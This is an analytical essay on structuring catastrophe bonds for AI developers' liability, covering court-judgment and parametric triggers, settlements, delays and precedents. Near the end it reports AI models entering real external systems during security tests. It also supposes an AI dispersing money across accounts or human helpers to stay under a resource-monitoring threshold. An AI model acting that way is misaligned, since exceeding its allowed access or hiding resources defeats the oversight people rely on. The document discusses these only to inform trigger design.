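Victims first have to know whom to sue. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of someone whose bank password is stolen with an AI's help and who may never learn that AI was involved. Investigators would look into a blackout, but they might still need months to identify the model involved.

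The victims must then prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty means that the developer owed them reasonable care. OpenAI disputes that it had such a duty in a lawsuit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

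Breach means the developer failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by leaving out a safeguard that its competitors use. Courts treat a departure from industry practice as strong evidence of breach. Judges and juries would need experts to explain the technology, and many of the best-qualified experts have professional ties to the developers.

The victims must prove that the developer's carelessness caused the blackout. If a criminal directed the AI, the developer can argue that the crime was unforeseeable and so broke the chain of causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect state courts to disagree about this, as they have about gunmakers' liability for shootings. The developers' own public warnings about misuse would help the victims, because a developer that has warned of a danger can't easily call it unforeseeable.

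The damage must also be of a kind the law compensates. The bereaved families and the factory's owner would meet this test, but the shops probably would not, because American courts rarely allow negligence claims for lost income alone. In 2019, California's Supreme Court applied that rule to local businesses that lost income after the Aliso Canyon gas leak drove thousands of households from their homes near Los Angeles, and held that they could not recover it.

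If the victims succeed, the court enters a judgment for a sum of money, and the developer can appeal. Suppose the victims have an independent 80% chance of proving each of the four elements. They would win 0.8⁴, or 41%, of their cases. The yearly chance of a payout on the example bond would then fall from 2% to about 0.8%, and the expected loss from $10 million to $4.1 million. In the other 59% of cases, the developer owes no damages and needs no cover for them, but the victims receive nothing, so a court-judgment trigger insures the developer better than it insures the public.

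### Choosing the wording

The contract first has to state whether a judgment counts before the appeals are over. In 1994, a jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages for the Exxon Valdez oil spill. An appeals court later halved the award, and in 2008 the Supreme Court cut it to $507.5 million. A bond that paid out when punitive damages passed $1 billion would have been triggered by the jury's award but not by the final amount.

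Waiting for the final judgment can leave the sponsor without the money it needs during an appeal. A defendant that appeals must normally guarantee that it can pay if it loses. In 1985, a Texas jury ordered the oil company Texaco to pay $10.5 billion to a rival, Pennzoil. Texaco could not supply the guarantee and filed for bankruptcy in 1987, while it was still appealing. It later settled for $3 billion. A good compromise would be to let the bond's collateral serve as the guarantee after the first judgment, if the court accepts it, and to pay it out only if the judgment survives the appeal.

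Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors contains a definition of "final" that a bond could apply to judgments. The settlement takes effect when the time for appeals expires or when any appeal ends, whichever is later, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

The contract should also name the courts whose judgments count. In 2011, a court in Ecuador ordered Chevron to pay billions of dollars for oil pollution, but three years later a federal judge in New York found that the plaintiffs' lawyers had obtained the judgment by fraud. Limiting the trigger to judgments that victims can enforce in the developer's home country would protect investors from losing money to a judgment like that, without excluding foreign victims, who can often sue there.

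One catastrophe could lead to hundreds of lawsuits, so the contract has to add up the awards from different courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in October 2026, although they shared lawyers and large parts of their complaints were identical. State officials often seek civil penalties as well as compensation. Penalties usually go to the state and not to victims, so a bond meant for compensation should not count them.

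Arbitration is a private alternative to court, and many companies' terms of service require customers to use it. Hearings are usually confidential, so investors could not check how the arbitrator reached the award. The bond could count an award once a court has confirmed it. Most victims of a blackout would have no contract with the developer, so they could go straight to court.

The trigger should exclude punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim. California and some other states do not let insurers cover them, because the punishment would then fall on someone else. Punitive damages could also make the bond pay for a near miss. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil calls some harms "practically non-compensable" because nobody could sue or collect afterwards. He proposes awarding punitive damages in smaller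 cases that could easily have gone much worse, so that developers pay for the risk in advance. That may be sensible liability law, but the bond should not cover near misses.

Defence costs can be large even when the developer wins. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that plaintiffs can obtain extensive evidence about a company's design decisions and internal tests long before a trial. But the developer decides how much to spend on its lawyers, so if defence costs counted without limit, it could move closer to the payout threshold by spending more. The contract should exclude these costs or allow a fixed amount for them.

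### The case for using a court

A trigger based on court awards appeals to the developer mainly because, like any indemnity trigger, it has low basis risk. It also benefits investors, because a judge has no stake in the bond and no reason to want the developer's business.

Courts can also obtain better evidence than a private panel can. An outside evaluator depends on an access agreement with the developer, whereas a court can order the developer to hand over its records and question its engineers under oath. Each side can challenge the other's experts. In AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil suggest that the most convincing evidence for a trigger would be real incidents that test whether the legal system can assign responsibility.

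However, a jury decides only the questions in the lawsuit, which may not cover everything needed to apply the bond contract. It might find that the developer was negligent and owes $1.2 billion without saying whether the losses came from one event or several. The panel would still have to compare the judgment with the contract's definition of a covered event, though it would have a full trial record to work from.

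### Most disputes settle

Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the vast majority of viable injury claims settle before judgment. Suppose that three in four lawsuits over AI catastrophes settled, and that victims won 41% of the rest, as above. A bond that paid only on court judgments would then pay out after about one covered catastrophe in ten.

Some settlements would be hard to count even if the contract allowed them. In 2025, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the January 6 Capitol riot. Meta settled within months by engaging him to advise it on political bias and false statements in its models, a role that is hard to value in dollars. If Starbuck had won in court, the judgment would have stated an amount. For example, a Brazilian court ordered Google to pay about $4,000 after its Gemini model wrongly named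 a man as the owner of a betting site.

Anthropic's copyright case involved far more money. Authors sued in 2024, and a judge ruled the following summer that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The settlement was three times the collateral of the example bond, but no court awarded damages.

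The case also shows how a "final judgment" trigger could be disputed after a settlement. The court entered final judgment when it approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). A developer in Anthropic's position could argue that this met the trigger, but investors would reply that no court had decided what the developer owed. A bond meant to exclude settlements should require damages awarded after a contested trial. Otherwise the developer and the victims could agree on a sum and ask a judge to enter it as a judgment.

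The terms of a bond that covers settlements have to specify which date counts. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, the parties reached their agreement in September 2025, and the court approved it more than ten months later. According to Pawlak (2026), class members would receive nothing before the end of 2026, and Anthropic's instalments run to September 2027. A bond that matured in December 2025 would have covered the settlement if the agreement date counted, but not if the approval date did.

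The larger problem is that the trigger can change how the developer bargains. Suppose the example bond pays its full $500 million once the developer's liability reaches $1 billion. After a catastrophe, the developer has an even chance of owing $2 billion or nothing at trial, and the victims offer to settle for $900 million. The table shows what each choice would cost the developer after any payout from the bond, ignoring legal fees.

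| Terms of the bond | Settle for $900 million | Settle for $1 billion | Go to trial, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bond | $900 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Only judgments count | $900 million | $1 billion | $750 million |
| Judgments and settlements count | $900 million | $500 million | $750 million |

Without a bond, the developer accepts the victims' offer to settle for $900 million. If the bond pays out only on judgments, the developer does better on average by going to trial, so the victims wait for years and may get nothing. If the bond also pays out on settlements, the developer's cheapest choice is to pay the victims $100 million more than they asked for, which saves it $400 million and costs the investors all their collateral.

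Requiring the investors' consent would prevent such a deal, but it might also prevent fair ones. Investors would tend to refuse a $1 billion settlement because they would lose $500 million by approving it and only $250 million on average if the case went to trial. Dozens of funds might also need to vote. The contract could forbid investors to refuse unreasonably, but someone would then have to judge whether a refusal was reasonable.

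An independent claims reviewer, such as a retired judge or a law firm with no ties to either side, could estimate what a court would probably award, and the bond would count a settlement only up to that amount. The reviewer would need to read the frank opinion of the case that the developer's lawyers gave their client. The contract would have to keep that opinion legally confidential, or the victims' lawyers might demand it too.

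The reviewer is still needed when a judge has approved a class settlement, because judges check whether class members get enough, not whether the defendant paid too much. In the Anthropic case, for example, the judge found that the deal gave "meaningful relief" to authors and publishers.

No reviewer could reliably tell a $900 million case from a $1 billion one, so the payout should not jump at a single figure. Suppose instead that the bond pays 50 cents for each dollar of liability between $500 million and $1.5 billion. Settling for $900 million then costs the developer $700 million, while settling for $1 billion or going to trial costs it $750 million, so it would accept the victims' offer. Investors would also have reason to accept, because they would lose $200 million instead of the $250 million they would expect to lose at trial. A proportional payout with a claims reviewer removes the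 worst incentive, though it would not fix every case.

### Harms that never reach judgment

A court may find nobody liable for a disaster. The developer may have taken every reasonable precaution, or the law may not compensate the kind of loss involved, such as the shops' losses in the blackout. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges also sometimes limit a company's liability because the total would be "enormous" or "indeterminate". This makes a court-judgment trigger less reliable for the largest disasters, which are the ones catastrophe bonds exist to cover.

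Bankruptcy can also prevent a judgment. When an American company files for bankruptcy, most lawsuits against it stop, and its creditors bring their claims to the bankruptcy court. A developer bankrupted by a catastrophe might therefore never face the judgment that would trigger its bond's payout. The trigger should count victims' claims that the bankruptcy court has accepted or estimated.

No bond can help after a disaster that leaves no working courts, but lesser emergencies can still delay trials. Many American courts suspended jury trials for months in 2020 because of COVID-19, and an AI-assisted pandemic or a long power grid failure could force them to do so again.

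### How long investors would wait

The Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989. The jury reached its verdict on punitive damages more than five years later, and the Supreme Court decided the final amount in June 2008, over 19 years after the spill.

The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, and a federal judge found in September 2014 that BP had been grossly negligent. In 2015, BP agreed to settle with the federal government and five states for about $20 billion, which was most of what it owed to governments. A court approved the settlement in April 2016, with payments spread over more than a decade. Most of that money would not have counted toward a trigger limited to contested awards.

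The November 2025 chatbot lawsuits are among the earliest tests of AI developers' liability for injuries. Lawyers filed seven cases against OpenAI in California on November 6, alleging that ChatGPT led users to suicide or caused delusions, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025). In January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped 13 cases so that they could share evidence and legal rulings, the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported.

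By December 1, 2026, more than a year after the first seven filings, the group had grown to 33. A central dispute was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would put it outside the stricter rules of product liability.

Suppose a catastrophe strikes at the end of the example bond's second year and a court gives final judgment at the end of year seven. That five-year wait would be short compared with the oil spill cases. The bond was due to end after year three, so its collateral stays locked up for an extension period of four years. At Reti and Weil's coupon of 10–14%, investors forgo $50 million to $70 million a year, or $200 million to $280 million in total, if the bond pays no coupon during the extension. If the developer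 keeps paying the coupon, it bears that cost on top of its legal fees.

The investors' true loss is a little smaller, because earning the same coupon elsewhere would have meant taking a similar risk, with an expected loss of about $10 million a year. Subtracting this leaves a cost of $40 million to $60 million for each year of delay. The developer could share this cost by paying a reduced coupon during the extension.

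Delays would affect the price even if most lawsuits failed. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a claim serious enough to lock the collateral, or 14% over three years. If each lock lasted four years beyond maturity, the average cost of delay would be about $8 million to $11 million per year of the bond's term. That is about as much as investors would expect to lose from the catastrophes under a perfect trigger.

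The contract must therefore carefully define what starts an extension. Filing a lawsuit costs a few hundred dollars, so a filing alone should not lock up $500 million. Waiting until a judge lets the case proceed would screen out weak claims, but a catastrophe late in the third year would leave no time for such a ruling. A better rule would require both a filed claim and a preliminary finding by the panel that the event was probably covered.

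The extension also needs a final date. A limit of ten years after the event would have been long enough for the main Deepwater Horizon settlement but not for Exxon's last appeal. If a case were still open on that date, a claims reviewer could estimate the likely award. That estimate would be less accurate than an actuary's estimate of a hurricane insurer's unpaid claims, because the reviewer can't rely on an average when there is only one lawsuit.

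### Earlier bonds on liability

Investors have already experienced long extensions. Oil Casualty Insurance Ltd. (OCIL), which insures energy companies, sponsored a bond called Avalon Re in 2005. It had three classes of notes, each worth $135 million, and covered injuries and property damage worldwide for which OCIL's customers might be liable, according to Canadian Underwriter (2005). Class C was the first to lose money, once OCIL's losses over three years passed $300 million.

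Hurricane Katrina cost OCIL the full limit of its policy. In December 2005, a fuel depot exploded at Buncefield in England. Claims Journal (2006) reported that OCIL expected to lose at least $140 million on the explosion, and perhaps the full $150 million limit. After these two losses, almost any further loss would reach the investors.

The bond was due to mature in June 2008, but OCIL extended it several times. One extension, of nine months to September 2009, was meant to allow a full assessment of the losses, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *Avalon Re further extended*. An English court did not rule on who was liable for the explosion until March 2009.

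Investors in the safer Class B notes also had to decide whether to wait or sell. In 2009, OCIL offered to buy some of their notes for up to $850 per $1,000 of face value, which was still above the market price, according to Artemis' *Oil Casualty Insurance Ltd. wants to buy back Avalon Re notes*.

Covered losses eventually reached $314.1 million, including $17.1 million from a steam pipe explosion in New York. The bond paid 90% of the amount above $300 million, or $12.69 million, all from Class C, according to Artemis' *Avalon Re Ltd*. Artemis attributes the other $297 million to Buncefield alone, but given the $150 million limit, that figure probably includes Katrina. Investors lost about 3% of the bond's $405 million. Class B holders who sold at a discount while the losses were uncertain also gave up money, although their notes did not have to cover any of the losses.

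A closer precedent for AI is Cal Phoenix Re, a 2018 bond that gave the Californian utility PG&E $200 million of cover for wildfire liability. That November, PG&E's equipment started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people, and the bond paid out in full. PG&E filed for bankruptcy and agreed to pay wildfire victims about $13.5 billion, so no jury had to set the damages. Like an AI developer, PG&E was insuring against harm from its own operations. But the losses were many times the bond's threshold, and California can make utilities pay for property damage from their equipment even if they were careful.

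More recent casualty securities often spread the risk over many policies. In a casualty sidecar, investors take a share of the premiums and claims on an insurer's liability business, and may exit after some years through a negotiated buy-out. Actuaries can estimate the unpaid claims because there are thousands of them. An AI bond that depends on one catastrophe would lack that advantage.

### What strict liability would change

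Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in a city. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but courts seldom add new activities to this category and usually do not apply the rule to products that have already been sold.

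Victims could also sue under product liability law, which is partly strict. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the few courts to consider the question had mostly treated software as a product only when it was part of a physical one. By 2026, Chambers described cases in which courts instead asked whether a particular feature worked like part of a traditional product. This approach gives victims a better chance, but the result would still depend on the feature and the court.

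Legislation could settle the matter sooner. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a model bill published by the Future of Life Institute in July 2026, would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It would apply when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, and developers could not force them into arbitration.

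In the earlier calculation, removing the need to prove breach would raise the victims' chance of winning from 41% to 51% (0.8³) and the example bond's expected loss from $4.1 million to $5.1 million a year. Trials should also be shorter, because nobody would need to establish what a careful developer would have done. The parties could still spend years disputing whether the model caused the harm, how much the harm cost and, in the first cases, what the new law meant.

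Strict liability would make court outcomes more certain, which would probably lead to more settlements because the two sides would have less to disagree about. A bond that counted only contested judgments might then pay less often under strict liability than under negligence. A sponsor that expects a strict liability law should make sure the bond also counts reviewed settlements.

Some of the bill's details do not match the covered event in the example. The example's draft definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A disaster with 60 deaths and few injuries would meet that threshold, but the victims would still have to prove negligence. The bill also adds up harm over any 12-month period, while the bond covers a single event. Victims would have six years from discovering an injury to sue, twice the bond's term, so the bond needs its own deadline for reporting claims.

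If several developers contributed to a disaster, the bill would let victims collect the whole sum from any of them. That developer could then recover the others' shares. The bond contract should require the developer to pass a fair part of any such recovery to the investors. Otherwise, the developer could be paid twice for the same loss.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that insurance reduces harm most when the law imposes liability without fault, makes one party solely responsible, or does both. The model bill moves toward sole responsibility by exempting businesses that deploy AI models and people who use them, but it can still hold several developers liable together.

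The law could also change during a bond's term. If a strict-liability law passed, investors who had priced the bond on negligence law would face a higher chance of losing their money. The contract could raise the coupon in that case, or count only damages that the developer would have owed under the law in force when the bond was sold. The first option is better, because the second would require a court or a reviewer to decide a negligence case that nobody had brought.

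## Paying when a measured event occurs

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025. Nine days after landfall, the government learned that its catastrophe bond would pay out in full, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026). A court judgment can take years. Jamaica's bond was quicker because it had a parametric trigger, which meant the payout depended only on the storm's path and air pressure, so nobody had to add up the damage or decide who was to blame.

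The same bond had paid nothing in 2024 after Hurricane Beryl, which also did serious damage. Because this kind of trigger doesn't depend on losses, it pays quickly but can also fail to pay after a disaster. For an AI bond, it is also unclear what to measure.

### The parts of a parametric trigger

Suppose the example bond is meant to cover blackouts like the one in the previous section, and it pays out when at least 2 million homes and businesses in the United States have been without electricity for 48 hours.

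The measured quantity is the number of customers without power. In *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan advise choosing quantities that follow losses closely, are easy to measure and have a long enough record to show what is normal. Power cuts fit this advice well, since American utilities have recorded them for decades.

The data could come from the reports that utilities send to the US Department of Energy, which has no stake in the bond. The contract should name the exact report and state whether later corrections count, since a late reclassification cost Mariah Re's investors most of their money.

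The threshold is 2 million customers. A lower threshold would catch more catastrophes but also more ordinary failures. Madhav and colleagues recommend testing a draft trigger against past events, or invented ones if real events are rare, and adjusting it until it pays for the events it is meant to cover. They warn against fitting it to the most recent disaster.

The waiting period is how long the condition must last before it counts, in this case 48 hours. It screens out failures that engineers fix quickly.

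The payout scale determines how much collateral is released. The example bond pays everything at once, so it would release nothing if 1.99 million customers were without power and $500 million if 2.01 million were. If it paid $125 million at each of four thresholds, a small difference in the count would change the payout by at most $125 million. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026), a study of a bond on German windstorms, cites earlier research in which stepped payouts had less basis risk than all-or-nothing ones.

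The calculation agent must report the result by a fixed date.

The contract also needs a fallback in case the data are unavailable. A large blackout might prevent utilities from filing their reports. An outage at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 took the catastrophe bond charts on the Artemis website offline. The contract could name a second source, such as satellite images of city lights, and extend the deadline if both sources fail.

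This trigger would be hard to dispute, but it would pay whether or not AI caused the event. In February 2021, a winter storm cut power to more than 4 million homes and businesses in Texas, many of them for days. The bond would probably have paid the developer $500 million, even though a storm caused the outages. Hurricane bonds avoid this problem because they pay based on wind and air pressure, which are part of the hazard itself. The designer of an AI bond can measure harm without knowing whether AI caused it. The alternative is to measure what AI systems do, which may not lead to harm.

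### A bond on cloud outages

The closest precedent is Cumulus Re, a series of bonds on cloud computing failures. The German reinsurer Hannover Re covers insurers that sell cyber policies. If a large cloud provider failed for days, businesses that depend on it could claim from many of those insurers at once.

Hannover Re obtained $13.75 million of protection from the first cloud outage catastrophe bond in 2024. According to Parametrix's *First-Ever Cloud Outage Catastrophe Bond Issued* (2024), the bond would pay if specific cloud services in certain US regions stopped for longer than a stated waiting period. Parametrix monitors cloud services around the clock. It modelled the risk from its own record of past outages and is also the calculation agent.

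A second bond followed in 2025 for $20 million, and a third in 2026 for $35 million. Artemis' *Hannover Re renews Cumulus Re parametric cloud outage cat bond at $35m* (2026) reported that the first two had a waiting period of 24 hours and that the third had a different one, but did not give its length. Investors bought the 2026 notes at 93% of face value, so they paid about $32.6 million and will receive $35 million in April 2027 if there is no payout.

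The 2026 bond covers Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud in major US and European regions, according to Parametrix's *Cumulus Re cat bond renews 75% larger* (2026). It sorts the regions into three tiers by how much Hannover Re could lose, and each tier has its own payout formula, so a failure in a region that hosts thousands of insured businesses can trigger a larger payout than a failure in a region that hosts fewer.

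The AWS outage of October 20, 2025, an early test, disrupted thousands of companies, and some lost services completely. Amazon first reported a problem at 12:11 a.m. Pacific time. At 3:01 p.m., almost 15 hours later but well short of 24, it announced that all services were back to normal.

The outage was also less severe than its length suggests. The trigger has a severity threshold for each covered service, so a slow or partly working service may not count as an outage. Sharon Haran of Parametrix said that services were completely unavailable for only about 2.5 hours (Artemis, *Amazon AWS outage not a catastrophe for parametric cyber*, 2025). After that, Amazon's repairs greatly reduced the effects for more than half of the users in the region. Haran would not discuss the bond's terms, but Parametrix confirmed in 2026 that no event had triggered Cumulus Re in its first two years.

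The definition of an outage therefore matters as much as the waiting period. With a 12-hour waiting period, the bond would have paid if the outage was measured from Amazon's first report to its last, but not if only the time when services were completely unavailable counted. An AI bond would need to define an outage just as precisely, since a model can answer slowly, answer only some customers, or give everyone worse answers than the day before.

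Many cyber policies start to pay once an outage has lasted 8 to 12 hours, and some after 6, so a few of Hannover Re's client insurers may have faced claims from the AWS outage even though the bond paid nothing. Hannover Re intended the bond to cover much longer failures, and Haran expected that too few policies would pay out to make the event a catastrophe.

All three cloud providers had at least one significant outage in an important region in the second half of 2025, so the trigger has already avoided several possible false alarms. Nobody can yet tell how well it would detect a catastrophe, because none has occurred.

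A trigger that monitors only cloud regions could miss technology failures that occur elsewhere. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites the incident as a case where parametric triggers and actual losses diverged. A cloud-region trigger could miss such an event because the fault was in customers' own computers. It could also miss a flaw in a popular AI model that gave thousands of businesses bad answers while the model's servers ran normally.

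### One bond, two hurricanes

In 2024, the World Bank sold investors the Jamaican bond that paid out after Hurricane Melissa, and gave Jamaica a matching insurance contract for four hurricane seasons. The trigger used the storm's path and its central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms.

Beryl arrived in July 2024, in the bond's first season. The actuary Xuan You explains in *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* that Jamaica received nothing from the bond because the storm's pressure did not fall low enough to meet the threshold. Bloomberg Law's *Catastrophe Bonds Absorb ‘Black Swan’ Event Dealt by Melissa* (2025) reports that the result led to calls to rethink whether such bonds suit developing countries.

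Hurricane Melissa was the most powerful storm ever to make landfall in Jamaica. The calculation agent, AIR Worldwide, used US National Hurricane Center data on the storm's path and pressure and found that it qualified for a full payout, as the World Bank (2025) announced on November 7. Investors lost all their principal, and Jamaica had received the $150 million by December.

Jamaica had arranged the bond for only the rarest and most severe storms and had other cover for the rest. The World Bank's *Jamaica preparedness delivers after devastating hurricane* (2025) reports that a regional insurance pool for Caribbean governments confirmed a payment of $70.8 million within days of Melissa and later added $21.1 million for heavy rain. Beryl's failure to trigger the bond was therefore partly a result of its design, not a measurement error. That was little comfort to people who had lost their homes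 and had heard that the country was insured. An AI developer with a parametric bond would also need other insurance for losses below the threshold, and it should publish examples of disasters the bond would not cover.

The World Bank issued a replacement with $200 million of cover in May 2026. The new bond divides the map into 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold, so a weaker storm can trigger a payout if it passes close to where people live. The payout rises from 30% to 100% of the collateral as the pressure falls. The yearly chance of some payout is 3.86%, and the chance of a full one is 1.08%.

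The sliding scale only partly solves the all-or-nothing problem, because the smallest payout is $60 million and Jamaica still gets nothing from a storm that just misses the threshold. Investors evidently did not mind losing money under clear rules, since 25 bought the new bond, compared with 15 for the earlier one, which lost all its principal after Melissa.

### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds had a much more complicated trigger. Donors had been slow to send money during the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, so in 2017 the World Bank arranged up to $425 million of cover for the poorest countries through bonds and similar contracts called swaps. Donors paid the premiums.

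The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the trigger's conditions for a coronavirus. There had to be at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank. More than one country had to have at least 20 deaths. Laboratories had to have confirmed more than 20% of the cases, and at least 12 weeks had to have passed since the outbreak began. Cases in the eligible countries also had to be growing exponentially.

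The table shows how long this took for COVID-19. Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond* gives the start date and the failed growth test, and Freethink's *Why aren’t the World Bank’s pandemic bonds helping fight COVID-19?* gives the dates on which the first two countries reached 20 deaths.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2019 | The outbreak begins, for the purposes of the bonds |
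| January 23, 2020 | China passes 20 deaths |
| February 27 | Iran becomes the second country to reach 20 deaths |
| March 24 | The 12-week waiting period ends |
| Early April | The growth test fails |
| April 16 | AIR Worldwide's report finds that growth meets the test, using data from March 31 to April 13 |
| April 27 | The fund's steering body divides $195.84 million among 64 countries |
| September 30 | The last of the money has reached them |

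The waiting period alone ruled out any payment before late March. The growth test then added about three weeks, and the transfers took another five months. Money can be slow to arrive even when a trigger fires on time (see the section on escrow).

The growth test was hard for outsiders to check. In the week of the first result, one asset manager calculated that investors would lose money, while another thought growth was still too slow to trigger a payout, according to Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic*. Madhav and colleagues write that the method and data were too hard to obtain for others to repeat the calculation quickly.

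They suspect that the test was a compromise between countries, which wanted money early and with few conditions, and investors, who wanted proof that the epidemic was real and still getting worse. Developers and investors would probably bargain over an AI trigger in the same way. Each condition they added would prevent some false alarms but could also stop the bond from paying out after a real catastrophe.

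The bonds had earlier paid nothing when Ebola killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020, because the disease hardly spread beyond the country's borders. A separate cash fund with looser rules supplied $50 million. Madhav and colleagues argue that the critics should have objected to the definition of the covered event, because the World Bank had designed the bonds for epidemics that cross borders.

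The COVID-19 payout also depended on how the cover was split into two classes. A coronavirus outbreak could trigger payment of all of the riskier class, worth $150 million, but only a sixth of the safer one, worth $275 million. The payout was therefore $195.84 million rather than the full $425 million. The bonds and swaps matured in July 2020, and the World Bank did not renew them.

### What could an AI bond measure?

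No AI measurement has yet been accepted as a trigger, and Leung and colleagues say this is why nobody has issued a catastrophe bond on the failure of a widely used AI model. They consider a provider's outage, its return to an earlier version of a model, and its published account of what went wrong as possible triggers, and conclude that all three may fail to match insured losses closely. Unlike a hurricane, a flaw in a model does not arrive from outside and has no recognized scale of severity. They expect catastrophe bonds to come after simpler arrangements, such as using several AI providers or forming a mutual insurance pool, once there is enough incident data to define a trigger.

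*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which models the insurance risks of selling AI services, also finds too little loss data to estimate how AI catastrophes would affect many customers at once. The only substitutes it suggests are data on cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and faulty model releases. These could help to price a bond on interrupted service, but they are much less useful for estimating how often a working model might help to cause a disaster.

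**Provider outage.** An outage is easy to measure because an independent firm could send requests to a model every minute and record the failures. But outages mostly reflect technical faults. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of the incidents it examined at Microsoft. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, operations and the inference engine, which is the software that runs the model. None of these categories would include a model that runs normally while helping a criminal.

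An outage trigger might suit an insurer whose customers depend on the model, as Cumulus Re suits Hannover Re. It would be dangerous in a bond sponsored by the developer, which can cause an outage by switching the model off. If the bond paid $500 million after a 24-hour outage, a developer that would lose less than that from a day's shutdown could profit by ordering one. Investors would want to exclude deliberate shutdowns, but a responsible developer would also order a shutdown in a catastrophe.

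**Model withdrawal.** A bond could instead pay when a developer or government takes a model off the market for safety reasons. According to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis of the government's control over model releases, the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The withdrawal was a real test of this idea, and it happened without a disaster on the scale of the example bond's covered event.

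The models were unavailable for 19 days. A bond with a 14-day waiting period would have paid out $500 million by mistake, while a bond with a 30-day one would have paid nothing. Choosing 30 days for that reason would be the error Madhav and colleagues warn about, because the next dispute between a developer and the government could last for months.

Madhav and colleagues also point out that officials may become more or less willing to declare an emergency if the declaration releases money. A bond that pays when officials order a model withdrawn could affect their decisions in the same way. It would also miss catastrophes involving stolen or openly published models, which nobody can withdraw.

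**Unauthorised access.** Reti and Weil's own example in AI Frontiers is an AI gaining access to resources above some threshold, which is closer to the disasters people fear. The resources might be money, computing power or other organizations' systems. AI models gained access of this last kind in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discusses four cases in which its models entered real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

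A trigger that paid for any unauthorized entry would have fired for all three developers. If each had sponsored a $500 million bond, investors would have lost $1.5 billion even though no catastrophe had occurred. The contract could pay only when intrusions affect at least 100 organizations, but it would then miss a single intrusion at a power grid operator. It could also exclude security tests, but then it would not pay if a test caused a catastrophe.

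A threshold in dollars or computing power has a different flaw, which is that it would work best on an AI that didn't hide its resources. An AI that spread its money across many accounts, or held it through human helpers as in the earlier example, might stay below the threshold until the harm was done.

**A reported serious incident.** The reporting laws described earlier could supply a dated official document, and the bond could pay when the developer files one. But an incident can be legally "serious" and still be far smaller than a catastrophe, and the developer would be writing the document that triggers its own payout. A report would therefore be more useful for starting an investigation than for releasing money. Public lists of incidents are no better as triggers. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study that collected 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026, and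 note that such records show which problems are common and how severe they are, but not how many insurance claims follow or what the claims cost.

The most promising option is probably to measure the harm and ask the expert panel about the cause. The blackout trigger could require both that 2 million customers lose power for 48 hours and that the panel find, within 60 days, that the developer's model contributed materially to the blackout. The Texas storm would fail the second condition, and the incidents of 2026 would fail the first. The bond would pay later than Jamaica's did but much sooner than one that waits for a court judgment.

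If the panel missed its 60-day deadline, the substitute certifier would decide. This design would cover only blackouts. The developer would need other measurements for disasters such as a card payment system failure or a pathogen release, and somebody would have to think of each disaster in advance.

### Who controls the data

Between July 2016 and June 2017, people in southeastern Colorado tampered with rain gauges to collect on crop insurance that paid out when rainfall was low. They filled gauges with silicone, cut wires and covered some gauges with farm equipment. Two farmers later pleaded guilty, received short prison sentences and agreed to pay more than $6.5 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*. Some of the gauges belonged to the federal government, so using an official data source does not prevent tampering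 if the insured party can reach the instruments.

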